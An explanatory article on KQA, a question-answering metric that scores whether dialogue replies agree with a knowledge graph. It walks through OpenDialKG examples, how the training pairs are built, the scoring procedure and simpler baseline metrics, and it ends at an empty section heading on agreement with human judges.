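# Checking dialogue replies against a knowledge graph by question answering

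## What does it mean for a reply to be faithful to a knowledge graph?

Some dialogue systems look up facts before they answer a user, often in a knowledge graph, which is a collection of entities (such as people, films and books) joined by named relations. A system with access to the right facts can still state wrong ones, and researchers who compare systems cannot read every reply. One family of automatic metrics therefore checks replies with a question-answering model, by comparing the model's answers with the graph.

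Suppose a user asks a system what it knows about the actor Adam Brown, whom the graph lists in the cast of three *Hobbit* films. One system replies that he starred in *King Kong*, and another names the second and third *Hobbit* films. Both replies appear in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Kang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SURGE, the system that gave the second reply, and KQA, a metric based on question answering.

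Each fact in the graph is a triplet (h, r, t) of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (*The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*, starred actors, Adam Brown). The graph is a set of these triplets, with h and t in the set of entities E and r in the set of relations R. A triplet can also run backwards, from the actor to the film, if the relation has an inverse. The dialogue history is the user's question and everything before it. The generated reply is what the system produces next. The reference reply, which the papers call the gold response, is the one in the dataset that a person wrote at the same point, here "Yes, he was in the movie The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey."

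A system rarely works with the whole graph. It keeps only the k-hop subgraph, which is everything within k steps of the entities in the conversation. *Space Efficient Context Encoding for Non-Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Graph Attention Transformer* (Galetzka, Rose and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a conversation about *Pulp Fiction*, where one step leads to Samuel L. Jackson and a second leads from him to *Goodfellas*. Kang and colleagues found that even among one-hop facts, only 12.6% in their main dataset were useful for the reply.

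*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) counts a reply as a hallucination when it makes a factual statement that no valid path in the k-hop subgraph supports. Whether a reply counts as faithful therefore depends on k. In the *Pulp Fiction* conversation, a remark that Jackson was in *Goodfellas* is faithful if k is 2 and a hallucination if k is 1.

### Faithful and true come apart

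A reply is faithful to a knowledge graph if it agrees with the graph, even where the graph is wrong. Kang and colleagues show a conversation about the book *Wicked* for which the graph gives two release years, 2008 and 2014. SURGE answered 2008, but 2014 would have been just as faithful. The same graph lists Ray Bradbury as a writer of *Moby Dick*, presumably because he co-wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film. If a user asks who wrote the novel and the system names Bradbury, the reply is faithful to the graph but false.

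The opposite case is a true statement that the source does not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied this in one-sentence summaries of news articles, where the source is the article instead of a graph. One article described Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and a summarization system correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. They would accept such additions if they improve the summary, but note that the field had not agreed on this.

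The question made little practical difference in their data, because over 90% of the details that summaries brought in from outside the article were wrong. That figure may not carry over to knowledge graphs. A graph is much sparser than the world it describes, and the one used in most of this research was built to leave out less prominent entities, so a correct remark about a minor actor can easily have no matching triplet. The graph alone therefore shows only that the *King Kong* reply is unsupported, and calling it false requires outside knowledge.

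### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by where their material comes from, and Dziri and colleagues applied the distinction to knowledge graphs. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that matches no valid triplet in the subgraph. Their example is a reply that names Jay Roach as the director of *Titanic*, a film with no link to him in the one-hop subgraph. An intrinsic hallucination relates entities from the subgraph wrongly, such as a reply that Roach "produced" *Meet the Parents* when the graph connects him to the film in another way. (This example doesn't quite fit the formal definition, which requires that no direct path join the two entities.) Swapping a triplet's head and tail also produces an intrinsic hallucination, as in "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo", which reverses the author and the book.

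To measure how common each type is, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on dialogues with their triplets. Three human annotators then judged each of 1,500 replies, 300 from each of five ways of choosing the next word. With greedy search, which always picks the likeliest word, 17.66% of replies had only extrinsic hallucinations, 2.00% only intrinsic ones and 1.66% both. With top-k sampling, which picks at random among the 20 likeliest words, the figures were 28.33%, 7.00% and 5.00%. These rates come from an old, small model and are a poor guide to current ones. In a typical extrinsic case, a reply credited Roald Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, while the graph listed *The BFG* and *James and the Giant Peach*. The higher share of extrinsic hallucinations matters more here than the exact rates, because a metric built on entities has the best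 chance of catching wrong names like these.

### The two datasets

Most of the evidence on these metrics comes from the dataset *OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Crowd workers chatted in pairs. One worker opened the conversation with a given entity. The other saw a list of facts one or two hops from it in the graph, chose a fitting one and wrote a message around it. The dataset therefore records the triplets behind the message, which later papers call the gold knowledge. It has 15,673 dialogues and 91,209 turns, about four fifths of them on films and books and the rest on sports and music. The graph is a subset of Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, with 1,190,658 triplets over 100,813 entities and 1,358 relations.

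Kang and colleagues found that only 49% of the utterances in OpenDialKG come with gold knowledge. They kept the others too, using a standard language-processing tool to find entity names in the dialogue history and adding the triplets of any entity whose name matched exactly. *RHO (ρ)* (2022), which presents a different system for reducing hallucination, kept only dialogues with an annotated path. Two papers that report scores on OpenDialKG may therefore have used different sets of replies.

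Dziri and colleagues found that 54.80% of the human replies in OpenDialKG mention entities that neither the dialogue history nor the one-hop subgraph supports. Some of these entities must count as unsupported only because of the one-hop cutoff, since the workers who wrote the replies could choose facts two hops away. Even so, a reference reply may not be faithful, and training a system to imitate such replies also trains it to mention unsupported entities.

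The second dataset, KOMODIS, comes from *A Corpus of Controlled Opinionated and Knowledgeable Movie Discussions* (Galetzka, Eneh and Schlangen, 2020) and holds 7,519 dialogues about 500 films. Each worker received a profile with facts from the film database IMDb and opinions to defend. Release years and budgets fit naturally into triplets, but plot summaries and trivia are whole sentences. Opinions, such as one worker calling *Tokyo Story* "my favorite of all time", can't be checked against a film database. Kang and colleagues used the dialogues with a graph of 88,000 triplets and remarked that most of the replies require no knowledge. This makes KOMODIS the weaker test of a faithfulness metric.

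### Why word overlap is not enough

The usual automatic scores for generated text are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization. Both compare the generated reply with the reference reply. Roughly, BLEU measures how much of the reply's wording occurs in the reference, and ROUGE in its original form measures how much of the reference's wording occurs in the reply. The Adam Brown exchange shows how these scores can fail. The last row of this table is an invented reply that repeats the *King Kong* mistake in the reference's phrasing.

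| Reply | Does the graph support it? | Its words that occur in the reference | Reference words that it contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURGE's reply, naming the other two *Hobbit* films | Yes | 4 of 19 | 4 of 11 |
| "Adam Brown starred in King Kong. Have you seen it?" | No | 1 of 10 | 1 of 11 |
| "Yes, he was in the movie King Kong." | No | 6 of 8 | 6 of 11 |

The invented reply scores higher than SURGE's because it loses only a few matching words by getting a name wrong, whereas the human happened to mention a different *Hobbit* film from SURGE's and structured the sentence differently. Both scores can also count longer runs of words, which widens the gap because the invented reply shares six consecutive words with the reference and SURGE's reply shares at most two.

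Over a whole test set, too, word-overlap scores can largely miss the effect of giving a model facts from the graph. Kang and colleagues trained one small language model on the dialogue history alone and another on the history plus every fact in the subgraph. With the facts, the share of replies containing at least one entity the graph lists as a right answer rose from 13.03% to 44.25%, but BLEU on single words rose only from 15.79 to 15.95, and ROUGE on single words from 19.67 to 20.96.

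Summarization researchers met this problem earlier. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one system wrongly called Zac Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and wrote that he had been elected mayor. Its summary still scored 45.7 on single-word ROUGE, against 66.7 for a summary with no errors. Across their sample, ROUGE correlated less with human judgments of faithfulness than did scores from models that test whether the article entails the summary. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites this work as showing that ROUGE does not correlate with faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the original comparison supports, but even the weaker finding is enough reason to check against the source.

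### Finding an answer and scoring it

A better check would find the film title in the reply and ignore the wording around it. Extractive question answering does something close to that. The model receives a passage and a question and answers by marking a span of words in the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known dataset for the task, with 107,785 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation is water vapor that condenses and falls under gravity. The correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the span "gravity". The same kind of model can take a chatbot's reply as the passage and look for the name of an author or a film.

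Rajpurkar and colleagues score answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals a right answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the right answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

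Suppose the right answer is "Herman Melville" and the model marks "Herman". The one word it marked is correct, so precision is 1. It found one of the two correct words, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and exact match is 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the model gets its highest score against any of them, which is useful when an actor has three films in the graph.

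F1 gives partial credit because correct answers can differ by a few words. People who answered the SQuAD test questions scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most mismatches came from marking a few words more or less than someone else had ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). But F1 can give partial credit to a wrong name as well as a shortened one. For example, "Adam Sandler" in place of "Adam Brown" scores 0.5.

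### Two directions of checking

Precision and recall also apply to a reply as a whole. Recall measures whether the reply contains the right fact, and precision measures whether the graph supports everything in the reply. Suppose a system answers, "Adam Brown was in The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey and King Kong." The reply passes a recall check because it names the *Hobbit* film, but it fails a precision check because the graph doesn't support *King Kong*. A reply such as "I don't know about that" passes the precision check because it makes no unsupported statement, but it fails the recall check because it contains no fact. Dziri and colleagues' annotators classed 9.66% of the greedy replies as generic replies of this kind. KQA, which makes its questions from triplets, checks recall, while metrics that make their questions from the reply check precision.

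Precision is the harder of the two to automate. Galetzka, Rose and colleagues give the example of a reply that calls a film a crime movie and adds that the speaker prefers comedy. "Crime" and "comedy" both occur in the graph, but whether each is used correctly depends on what the user had asked, which the datasets do not label. They therefore had human annotators mark where replies agreed with the facts or contradicted them, and defined knowledge precision as agreements divided by agreements plus contradictions. Statements that do neither are not counted. In one of their dialogues, the system introduces *Ghost* as "the musical with brad pitt". The annotators compared "musical" with the genre on file, drama, and labelled it neutral. The example records no label for Brad Pitt, so the invented cast member did not lower the system's precision, while a budget of $24 million in place of $22 million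 counted as a contradiction.

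## How is a question-answering model trained on questions made from triplets?

KQA (Knowledge-verifying Question Answering) needs a question-answering model that picks out the name a reply gives, even when that name is wrong, because the metric then compares it with the graph. Kang and colleagues trained such a model on question-answer pairs made automatically from dialogues and triplets, as described in an appendix to their 2023 paper. A 2022 workshop paper by Kang, Kwak and colleagues, *Knowledge-Consistent Dialogue Generation with Knowledge Graphs*, had already presented SURGE with results on OpenDialKG, but its abstract does not mention KQA.

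### From a triplet to a training pair

Kang and colleagues start with dialogues whose reference reply names an entity in the graph. They then look for a triplet whose head appears in the dialogue history and whose tail appears in the reference reply. The head and relation become the question, the tail becomes the answer, and the history followed by the reply becomes the passage.

*Generative Subgraph Retrieval for Knowledge Graph-Grounded Dialog Generation* (Park, Joo and colleagues, 2024) reprints an OpenDialKG conversation in which one speaker recommends *The Looking Glass Wars* and the other asks who wrote it. The reference reply is "Yes Frank Beddor wrote it, who also wrote Seeing Redd." The graph contains the triplet (*The Looking Glass Wars*, written by, Frank Beddor). Its head appears in the dialogue history and its tail in the reply, so it gives a question like "The Looking Glass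 Wars written by", with the answer "Frank Beddor".

The graph also contains (*The Colour of Magic*, written by, Terry Pratchett), but this triplet produces no question because the reply doesn't name Pratchett. The remark about *Seeing Redd* produces no question either, because both names in that fact appear for the first time in the reply.

Nobody has to write questions or label answers, because each question is two strings from the graph and a text search finds the answer's position in the passage. The method also doesn't need the gold knowledge, which half of OpenDialKG's utterances lack.

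Because the search matches only names, it can pair a question with a sentence that doesn't answer it. Suppose the history mentions *Lost in Translation*, which Sofia Coppola both wrote and directed, and the reply is "Sofia Coppola directed it." If the graph has both facts, the rule produces a correct question about the director. It also produces a question about the writer and marks the same reply as the answer, though the reply is only about directing. Training on pairs like the second makes the model rely less on the relation. Kang and colleagues don't report how common these pairs are.

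### Swapping the answer

A model could do well on these pairs without reading the passage closely. The reference replies mostly agree with the graph, so the model could learn to associate *The Looking Glass Wars* with Frank Beddor and scan the passage for his name. That would be a serious fault in a metric. If a user had mentioned Beddor earlier in the conversation and the system then credited the book to someone else, the model might select Beddor's name from the history, and the metric would accept the false reply.

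Kang and colleagues therefore added altered copies of the pairs. They replaced the tail with another plausible entity and edited the reply to match. With Terry Pratchett as the replacement, the example becomes:

| | Original pair | Altered pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The Looking Glass Wars written by | The Looking Glass Wars written by |
| Reply at the end of the passage | Yes Frank Beddor wrote it, who also wrote Seeing Redd. | Yes Terry Pratchett wrote it, who also wrote Seeing Redd. |
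| Answer to mark | Frank Beddor | Terry Pratchett |

The question is the same in both columns, so the model can get both right only by reading the reply. It should mark whatever name the reply gives, even though the altered reply is false. Pratchett is only an illustration, but a realistic one, since Park and colleagues show that SURGE replied "Terry Pratchett" at this point in the conversation even though it had retrieved the correct triplet. A model that had only memorized facts would be of little use on that reply.

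Swapping doesn't prevent another shortcut. The answer is always in the last turn of the passage, which often contains only one name of the right type. A model could then learn to mark any author in the reply when the relation is "written by", without checking which book the reply is about. To prevent this, the training data would need replies that name two authors and two books, with a question about one of them. Some human replies happen to do this, but the recipe isn't designed to produce them.

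### The loss and the result

The model is BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018. It reads the question and the passage together and turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Call the vector for token i Tᵢ. For extractive question answering, training adds two more vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

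p_start(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The probability p_end(i) has the same form, with E in place of S. If the right answer runs from token s to token e, the standard loss is

L = −log p_start(s) − log p_end(e)

Some implementations halve this loss, which doesn't change what the model learns. For the altered pair above, a model that reads the reply might give the correct start a probability of 0.9 and the correct end 0.8, for a loss of 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. A model that relies on remembering the name Frank Beddor has no match for it in the reply, and might give the correct start and end only 0.1 each, for a loss of 4.61. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so the altered pairs make it rely less on memory.

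This method produced about 200,000 pairs. Kang and colleagues held out 10% for testing, and the model reached a token F1 of 88.89 on that set. This is slightly above the human score on SQuAD, but the two scores are hardly comparable because KQA answers are entity names, and the graph fixes their boundaries.

Some of the missing 11 points may come from questions with more than one right answer rather than from reading errors. In another conversation that Park and colleagues reprint, a user asks who stars in *Moneyball*, and both the reference reply and the graph name Brad Pitt and Tammy Blanchard. If each triplet becomes its own pair, the data contains the same question and passage twice with different right answers. At best, the model gives each answer a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of 2 × log 2, or 1.39, on each pair. If such a pair is in the test portion and the scorer accepts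 only one of the names, the model gets zero for marking the other.

### What the recipe leaves open

Kang and colleagues call the replacement entities plausible but don't specify how they chose them. They could have replaced an entity with one of the same type, such as an author with another author, or with any entity from the conversation's subgraph. The first option makes the altered reply read naturally and lets the model still use the answer's type as a clue. It is also unclear whether they replaced the original name when it appeared in the history too. If it stays there, the altered pair is a harder and more valuable test, because the model has to choose the name in the reply over a familiar one in the history.

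The paper also doesn't specify whether any training questions lack an answer. In the recipe as described, every passage contains the answer to its question. A model trained only this way isn't taught to leave a question unanswered, so when a reply is "I'm not sure", it will still mark some words as the answer, possibly a name from the history. BERT can learn to abstain if the training data include unanswerable questions, usually by pointing to a reserved position at the start of the input.

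The biggest reason to doubt the F1 of 88.89 is that Kang and colleagues don't say whether they split the pairs into training and test sets at random or by dialogue. The 200,000 pairs come to about 13 for each dialogue in OpenDialKG, so with a random split, nearly every test pair would share a dialogue with pairs in the training set. The model might even have trained on the same passage with one name changed. Its F1 on new conversations would then probably be lower. Splitting by dialogue would avoid this.

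Later work has not settled these points. Park and colleagues report KQA scores for their system, DialogGSR, but do not name the question-answering model used to compute them. The instructions in the system's code repository, *DialogGSR* (Park, Joo and colleagues, 2024), cover preparing OpenDialKG and training the system, but include no command for computing KQA.

This matters for comparing DialogGSR, which scores 54.61 on exact match, with the best version of SURGE, which scores 51.00. The DialogGSR paper's BLEU and ROUGE figures for the model without a graph are identical to those of Kang and colleagues, so the older systems' results, including KQA, were probably copied from there. If DialogGSR was then scored with a newly trained question-answering model, using different replacement entities or a different split, some of its 3.61-point lead could come from the change of model.

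### Other ways to word the question

"The Looking Glass Wars written by" is not how anyone asks about a book. Researchers who build question-answering systems for knowledge graphs have developed several ways to turn triplets into proper questions. These invented examples show what each might produce from the same part of the graph:

| Method | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Bare head and relation (KQA) | The Looking Glass Wars written by |
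| Template | Who wrote The Looking Glass Wars? |
| Generator trained on dialogues | Who wrote it? |
| Large language model | What else has the author of The Looking Glass Wars written? |

A template is a fixed sentence for each relation, with a gap for the head. Its main advantage over the bare form is that an existing model trained on SQuAD could answer the question without further training. Templates also help when relation names are obscure. OpenDialKG's graph represents Mila Kunis's marriage to Ashton Kutcher as a triplet from Kutcher to Kunis with the relation "romantic relationship (with celebrities)". To ask about Kunis's husband, KQA has to reverse this relation, and even a person would find the bare question hard to read. The drawback of templates is that someone has to write one for each of the graph's 1,358 relations, in both directions.

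*Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Linjordet and Balog, 2020) addresses information leakage in data made from templates. The same template can produce questions on both sides of a data split, so a model may score well by recognizing the wording. KQA's questions are even more repetitive, since every question about an author ends in the same two words. This repetition does less harm than it would elsewhere, because KQA uses exactly the same question form when it scores replies, and it is less of a concern than the shared dialogues.

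A trained generator learns from examples and can vary the wording of its questions. *Knowledge Graph Simple Question Answering for Unseen Domains* (2020) tested whether such questions are good training data for a model that identifies which relation a user is asking about. Its generator receives text showing how people express each relation, and its questions worked significantly better than those of a baseline generator. Raw Wikipedia sentences were better than no data from the new domain but much worse than generated questions, because their grammar differs so much from that of real questions. That result explains why KQA can use such crude questions. Real users never ask its model questions, so the wording only has to match between training and scoring.

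Generators can also fit a question into a conversation. In *Question Generation in Knowledge-Driven Dialog*, Faille, Brabant and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the small language model T5-small on KGConv, a dataset of 70,596 dialogues. Each question in KGConv is based on a triplet from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and each triplet has about 12 question wordings on average. Given the conversation and a set of triplets, the model first writes out the triplet it will ask about and then the question. For (Sitara Achakzai, birthplace, Afghanistan), the reference question is "Where was she born?"

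KQA would benefit from the variety of wordings, since a model trained on a dozen ways to ask about a birthplace depends less on any one phrase. The pronouns would be a drawback because they can be ambiguous, whereas a bare head and relation always names its entity. In one example from Faille and colleagues, the conversation turns from the astronomer William Herschel to his teacher, Nevil Maskelyne, and the generator then asks "where was he buried?", meaning Herschel. A question-answering model that marks Maskelyne's burial place has interpreted the question reasonably but would be scored as wrong. Faille and colleagues counted 29% to 36% of the pronouns as ambiguous in this way, though their rule ignores common sense and may count too many. When the generator was given only the text of the conversation, 62% of its feminine pronouns were errors.

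Large language models can write questions that join several facts. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, built a pipeline called SynthKGQA that works as follows:

1. It samples a random piece of the graph and gives it to a language model.
2. The model writes a question, the answer, the triplets needed to reach it and a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs.
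3. The pipeline runs the query on the graph, which exposes invented facts and returns every correct answer.
4. A second language model rewrites the question in more natural words.

For the last question in the table, the query would find every x, other than *The Looking Glass Wars*, that has the same author, and the results should include *Seeing Redd*. KQA can't generate a question about that part of the reference reply, because it uses one triplet at a time and needs the head to be in the history. The complete list of answers would also help with cases like *Moneyball*, where only one actor is marked as the answer and the model is penalized for choosing the other.

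Cattaneo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to produce 32,099 questions. In the test set, 67.9% of the questions need more than one step through the graph. None has the same answer as a training question, which makes the split much stricter than any that Kang and colleagues describe. Two people checked each of 150 test questions, and for 92.7% of them both found at most minor problems with clarity. GPT-4o-mini had already screened the test questions by trying to answer them from the right triplets, but it removed only 8 of 1,630, so the screening can't explain much of that result.

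These questions are meant for systems that search a graph, and training KQA's model on them would take further work. Each question would need a dialogue, a reply that contains the answer, and a copy of that reply with a different answer. The SPARQL check confirms that the graph supports an answer, but not that a given reply states it, so pairs like the one about *Lost in Translation* could still get through.

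## How does the metric score a generated reply?

To score a dialogue system, Kang and colleagues make questions from the test dialogues as they do for training, but replace the reference reply at the end of the passage with the generated one. The trained model then searches the generated reply for the answer. Because the accepted answers come from the graph, a reply can differ from the reference and still be right.

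### The procedure

For each turn in the test set, let x be the dialogue history, y* the reference reply and y the generated reply. Scoring then works as follows:

1. Find a triplet (h, r, t) in the graph whose head h appears in x and whose tail t appears in y*. If there is none, skip the turn.
2. Collect the answer candidates A(h, r), which are all the tail entities that the graph lists for h and r, including t.
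3. Use h and r as the question.
4. Join x and y to form the passage.
5. Run the question-answering model, which marks a span â in the passage.
6. Compare â with the candidates by exact match and token F1.
7. Average each score over all the questions.

With N questions, the exact-match score of a system is

KQA-EM = (1/N) Σᵢ max EM(âᵢ, a), with the maximum over all a in A(hᵢ, rᵢ)

where EM is exact match. The reference reply y* matters only in step 1.

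In the conversation about Adam Brown, the reference reply names *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*. Only the actor appears in the history, so the question needs the triplet in reverse, with him as the head. Park and colleagues mark a reversed relation with a tilde, which gives (Adam Brown, ~starred actors, *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*). The question amounts to "Which films starred Adam Brown?", and the answer candidates are the three *Hobbit* films.

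SURGE's reply names the second and third films. If the model marks either title, the span matches a candidate exactly and the reply scores 1, even though the reference mentions neither film. In the reply that names *King Kong*, the model should mark that title. It shares no words with any candidate, so exact match and F1 are both 0.

A correct reply can still lose points if the model marks the wrong stretch of text. SURGE's reply joins its two titles with "and", and the model might mark everything from the start of the first title to the end of the second. Exact match would then be 0 and F1 at most 0.67.

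### Every question gets an answer

A model that must always mark an answer will wrongly mark one even when the reply contains none. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, tested this with 20,000 artificial passages. For example, the passage for the question of who wrote *GOT* (*Game of Thrones*) was "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database". It contains the right name but doesn't identify him as the writer, so the correct response is that the question has no answer. KQA's model marked an answer in every passage.

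The 100% result follows almost directly from the design, since the model can't abstain and the passage contains only one name. Real replies rarely look like this. If a reply is something like "I'm not sure", the words the model marks usually match no candidate, so the score is 0, which is correct for a recall check. The forced answer is a problem when a correct name is present for another reason, such as appearing in the history.

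Sheikhi and colleagues propose a variant called LLM-KAT, in which a large language model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, reads the passage. It receives a triplet with one part missing, such as (*GOT*, written by, X), and copies the missing part from the passage. The instructions let it give several answers or declare the question impossible, and it did the latter for 78.92% of the artificial passages. X can also stand for the head, so (X, starred actors, Adam Brown) would work without reversing the relation.

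LLM-KAT's passage is only the turn being scored, so the model can't take answers from the history. But it also can't look up what a pronoun refers to. "Yes Frank Beddor wrote it" answers the question about *The Looking Glass Wars* only if "it" means that book, and the title is in an earlier turn.

### What the reference reply still decides

Park and colleagues describe KQA as measuring whether a reply contains "factually correct and necessary knowledge". It uses the graph to determine what is correct and the reference reply to determine what is necessary. The user asked an open question about Adam Brown, and the reference reply happened to mention a film. If a system instead gave his birthplace, and this matched the graph, the reply would be faithful and would answer the user, but it would score 0 because KQA's questions are only about films.

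This matters less when the user asks for a particular fact. In another conversation that Park and colleagues reprint, the user has forgotten whom Mila Kunis is married to, and the reference reply is "She's married to Ashton Kutcher." Almost any useful reply would name her husband, as the reference does. SURGE generated a reply saying she is married to Jennifer Lawrence, which KQA should reject.

Even here, the graph's relation is broader than the user's question because it covers romantic relationships in general. The answer candidates are everyone the relation connects to Kunis. If they include a former boyfriend, a reply that she is married to him scores 1. For the same reason, KQA would accept Ray Bradbury as the writer of the novel *Moby Dick*.

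Accepting every candidate is still better than accepting only the name in the reference reply. An actor may have dozens of films in the graph, and a system can't predict which one the human writer chose. With all of them accepted, the score no longer depends on picking the same film as the writer, though it still depends on picking the same relation.

### Which turns can be scored

Step 1 excludes much of the conversation. A turn gets a question only if one entity appears in the history, another appears in the reference reply, and a single triplet connects them. This usually excludes greetings and opinions, as well as some factual replies. For example, the history might mention *Pulp Fiction* and the reference might recommend *Goodfellas* because Samuel L. Jackson is in both. If neither speaker names him, the turn gets no question, because the films are two steps apart in the graph and no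 triplet joins them.

Kang and colleagues find the entities by picking out names with spaCy, an open-source library, and matching them exactly to names in the graph, as they do for turns without gold knowledge. This is quick and needs no training, but a mention counts only if spaCy recognizes it and it matches the graph's form of the name. For example, "the first Hobbit film" doesn't link to any entity. Pronouns don't either, although a question about "it" can still be scored if an earlier turn gives the title.

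*Retrieval-Augmented Neural Response Generation Using Logical Reasoning and Relevance Scoring* (2023) describes a more elaborate linking system that also handles mentions such as "she" and "the meeting". A trained model finds the mentions, and rules then weigh how similar each one is to a name in the graph and how recently the conversation referred to that entity. The system outputs links with probabilities. A metric using it could score more turns, but some of its questions would be based on doubtful links. Exact matching is easier to reproduce, because anyone with the same software and graph can rebuild the same questions.

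Another option is to use the gold knowledge that Moon and colleagues recorded in OpenDialKG. Sheikhi and colleagues did this and obtained about 37,000 turns paired with their triplets. This avoids mismatched questions like the one about the writer of *Lost in Translation*, but it leaves out the many turns without annotations, some of which contain usable facts.

Whichever method supplies the questions, they come only from turns where a person stated a fact that the graph supports. If a system invents something in a turn where the person only gave an opinion, KQA has no question for that turn, so the invention doesn't affect the average. A KQA score of 50% means that half the questions got an accepted answer. It doesn't mean that half of the system's replies are unfaithful, because some questions fail when a reply is vague or says something true about another subject.

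A turn can also yield more than one question, as with the two stars of *Moneyball*. The two questions have the same head, relation and candidates, so keeping both would count that turn twice. Implementers have to decide whether to keep one or both.

### Comparing the span with the candidates

Exact match extends easily to several candidates, since the span either equals one of them or doesn't. Token F1 needs a further rule, and Kang and colleagues don't say which they used. The obvious choice is SQuAD's rule of taking the highest. Two other rules are possible, and they give quite different results for the Adam Brown replies:

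| Span the model marks | Highest F1 over the candidates | F1 against the film in the reference | Mean F1 over the candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| *The Hobbit: The Desolation of Smaug* | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| *King Kong* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first rule treats the two correct films equally. The second undoes the benefit of collecting candidates, and the third penalizes any answer that names just one film. So it is reasonable to assume that KQA uses the highest F1, but researchers who reimplement the metric should state which rule they use.

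Taking the highest F1 has its own drawback, because the more candidates there are, the more likely a wrong name is to share a word with one of them. If the system had put Adam Brown in *The Lord of the Rings: The Return of the King*, the reply would score 0.20, because that title and *The Hobbit: The Desolation of Smaug* both contain "of". For a model without access to the graph, Park and colleagues report an exact match of 12.25 and an F1 of 20.69, so replies that failed on exact match still scored about 0.10 on average. Some of that score came from shortened or extended versions of correct names, but some probably came from accidental overlap.

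Exact match errs in the other direction, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) examined this in systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, using a language model to check whether each answer that failed exact match meant the same as the right one. Scores rose for every system tested, so exact match had been rejecting many correct answers. The effect may be smaller for KQA, whose model copies a name from a dialogue rather than writing a free answer, but people and chatbots often shorten names. A reply that includes "The Battle of the Five Armies" without "The Hobbit" scores 0 on exact match and 0.89 on F1.

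F1 gives no credit for some variants of a name. Sheikhi and colleagues mention "RDJ" for Robert Downey Jr. as a form that rule-based systems often miss. It shares no word with the full name, so a reply using it scores 0 on both measures even if the question-answering model marks it correctly.

### Three simpler rules

KQA needs a trained model to find the answer. Kang and colleagues used the same questions to compare it with three rules that don't need a trained model.

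String matching gives 1 if any answer candidate appears in the generated reply and 0 otherwise. It gives SURGE's reply 1 and the one about *King Kong* 0, as KQA should. The two measures also gave the model without the graph similar scores. But string matching ignores how the reply uses the name. For example, it gives 1 to the invented reply "Adam Brown starred in King Kong. Have you seen The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey?" because a correct title is present. A question-answering model that interprets the first sentence correctly will select "King Kong" as the answer, so KQA gives the reply 0. Cases like this are the main reason to prefer KQA, although its training data does little to teach the model to choose between two titles in one reply.

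Entity F1 compares names instead of words. With the answer candidates as the target, precision is the share of entities in the reply that are candidates, and recall is the share of candidates that appear in the reply. Unlike string matching, this penalizes a reply that adds a wrong film to a right one. But it also penalizes brief replies. If the graph lists 30 films for an actor and a reply correctly gives only one, recall is 1/30 and F1 is only 0.06. Entity F1 also depends on recognizing names in the reply, so recognition mistakes directly affect the score.

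Knowledge F1 comes from *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), which studied dialogue systems that draw on Wikipedia. It originally measured the word overlap between the generated reply and the passage that the human writer used. Kang and colleagues replaced the passage with the words of the question and all its answer candidates.

As a check, the original study also scored the human replies. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, they got a Knowledge F1 of 35.9, while repeating the passage got 100. On a dataset of conversations about films, the human replies got 5.21, and a model with no access to any passage got 6.6. A metric that ranks this model above people who had read the passage is measuring something other than good use of knowledge, at least on that dataset. Conversations about films contain many opinions and short remarks, which share few words with an encyclopedia.

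The Adam Brown replies show how the rules differ. The figures below exclude articles and punctuation, and the KQA column assumes the model marks one title correctly. The last reply is the invented one that copies the reference's phrasing.

| Reply | Word F1 against the reference | String matching | Entity F1 | Knowledge F1 | KQA exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference reply | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
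| SURGE, two other *Hobbit* films | 0.18 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |
| "Adam Brown starred in King Kong. Have you seen it?" | 0.11 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0 |
| "Yes, he was in the movie King Kong." | 0.67 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Unlike word overlap, Knowledge F1 doesn't reward copying the reference's phrasing, but it scores the first *King Kong* reply, which is false, almost as high as the human one. The false reply scores 0.23 because it repeats "Adam Brown starred" from the question, while the human reply loses points for using "he" and naming one film instead of three.

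## Do KQA scores agree with human judges?

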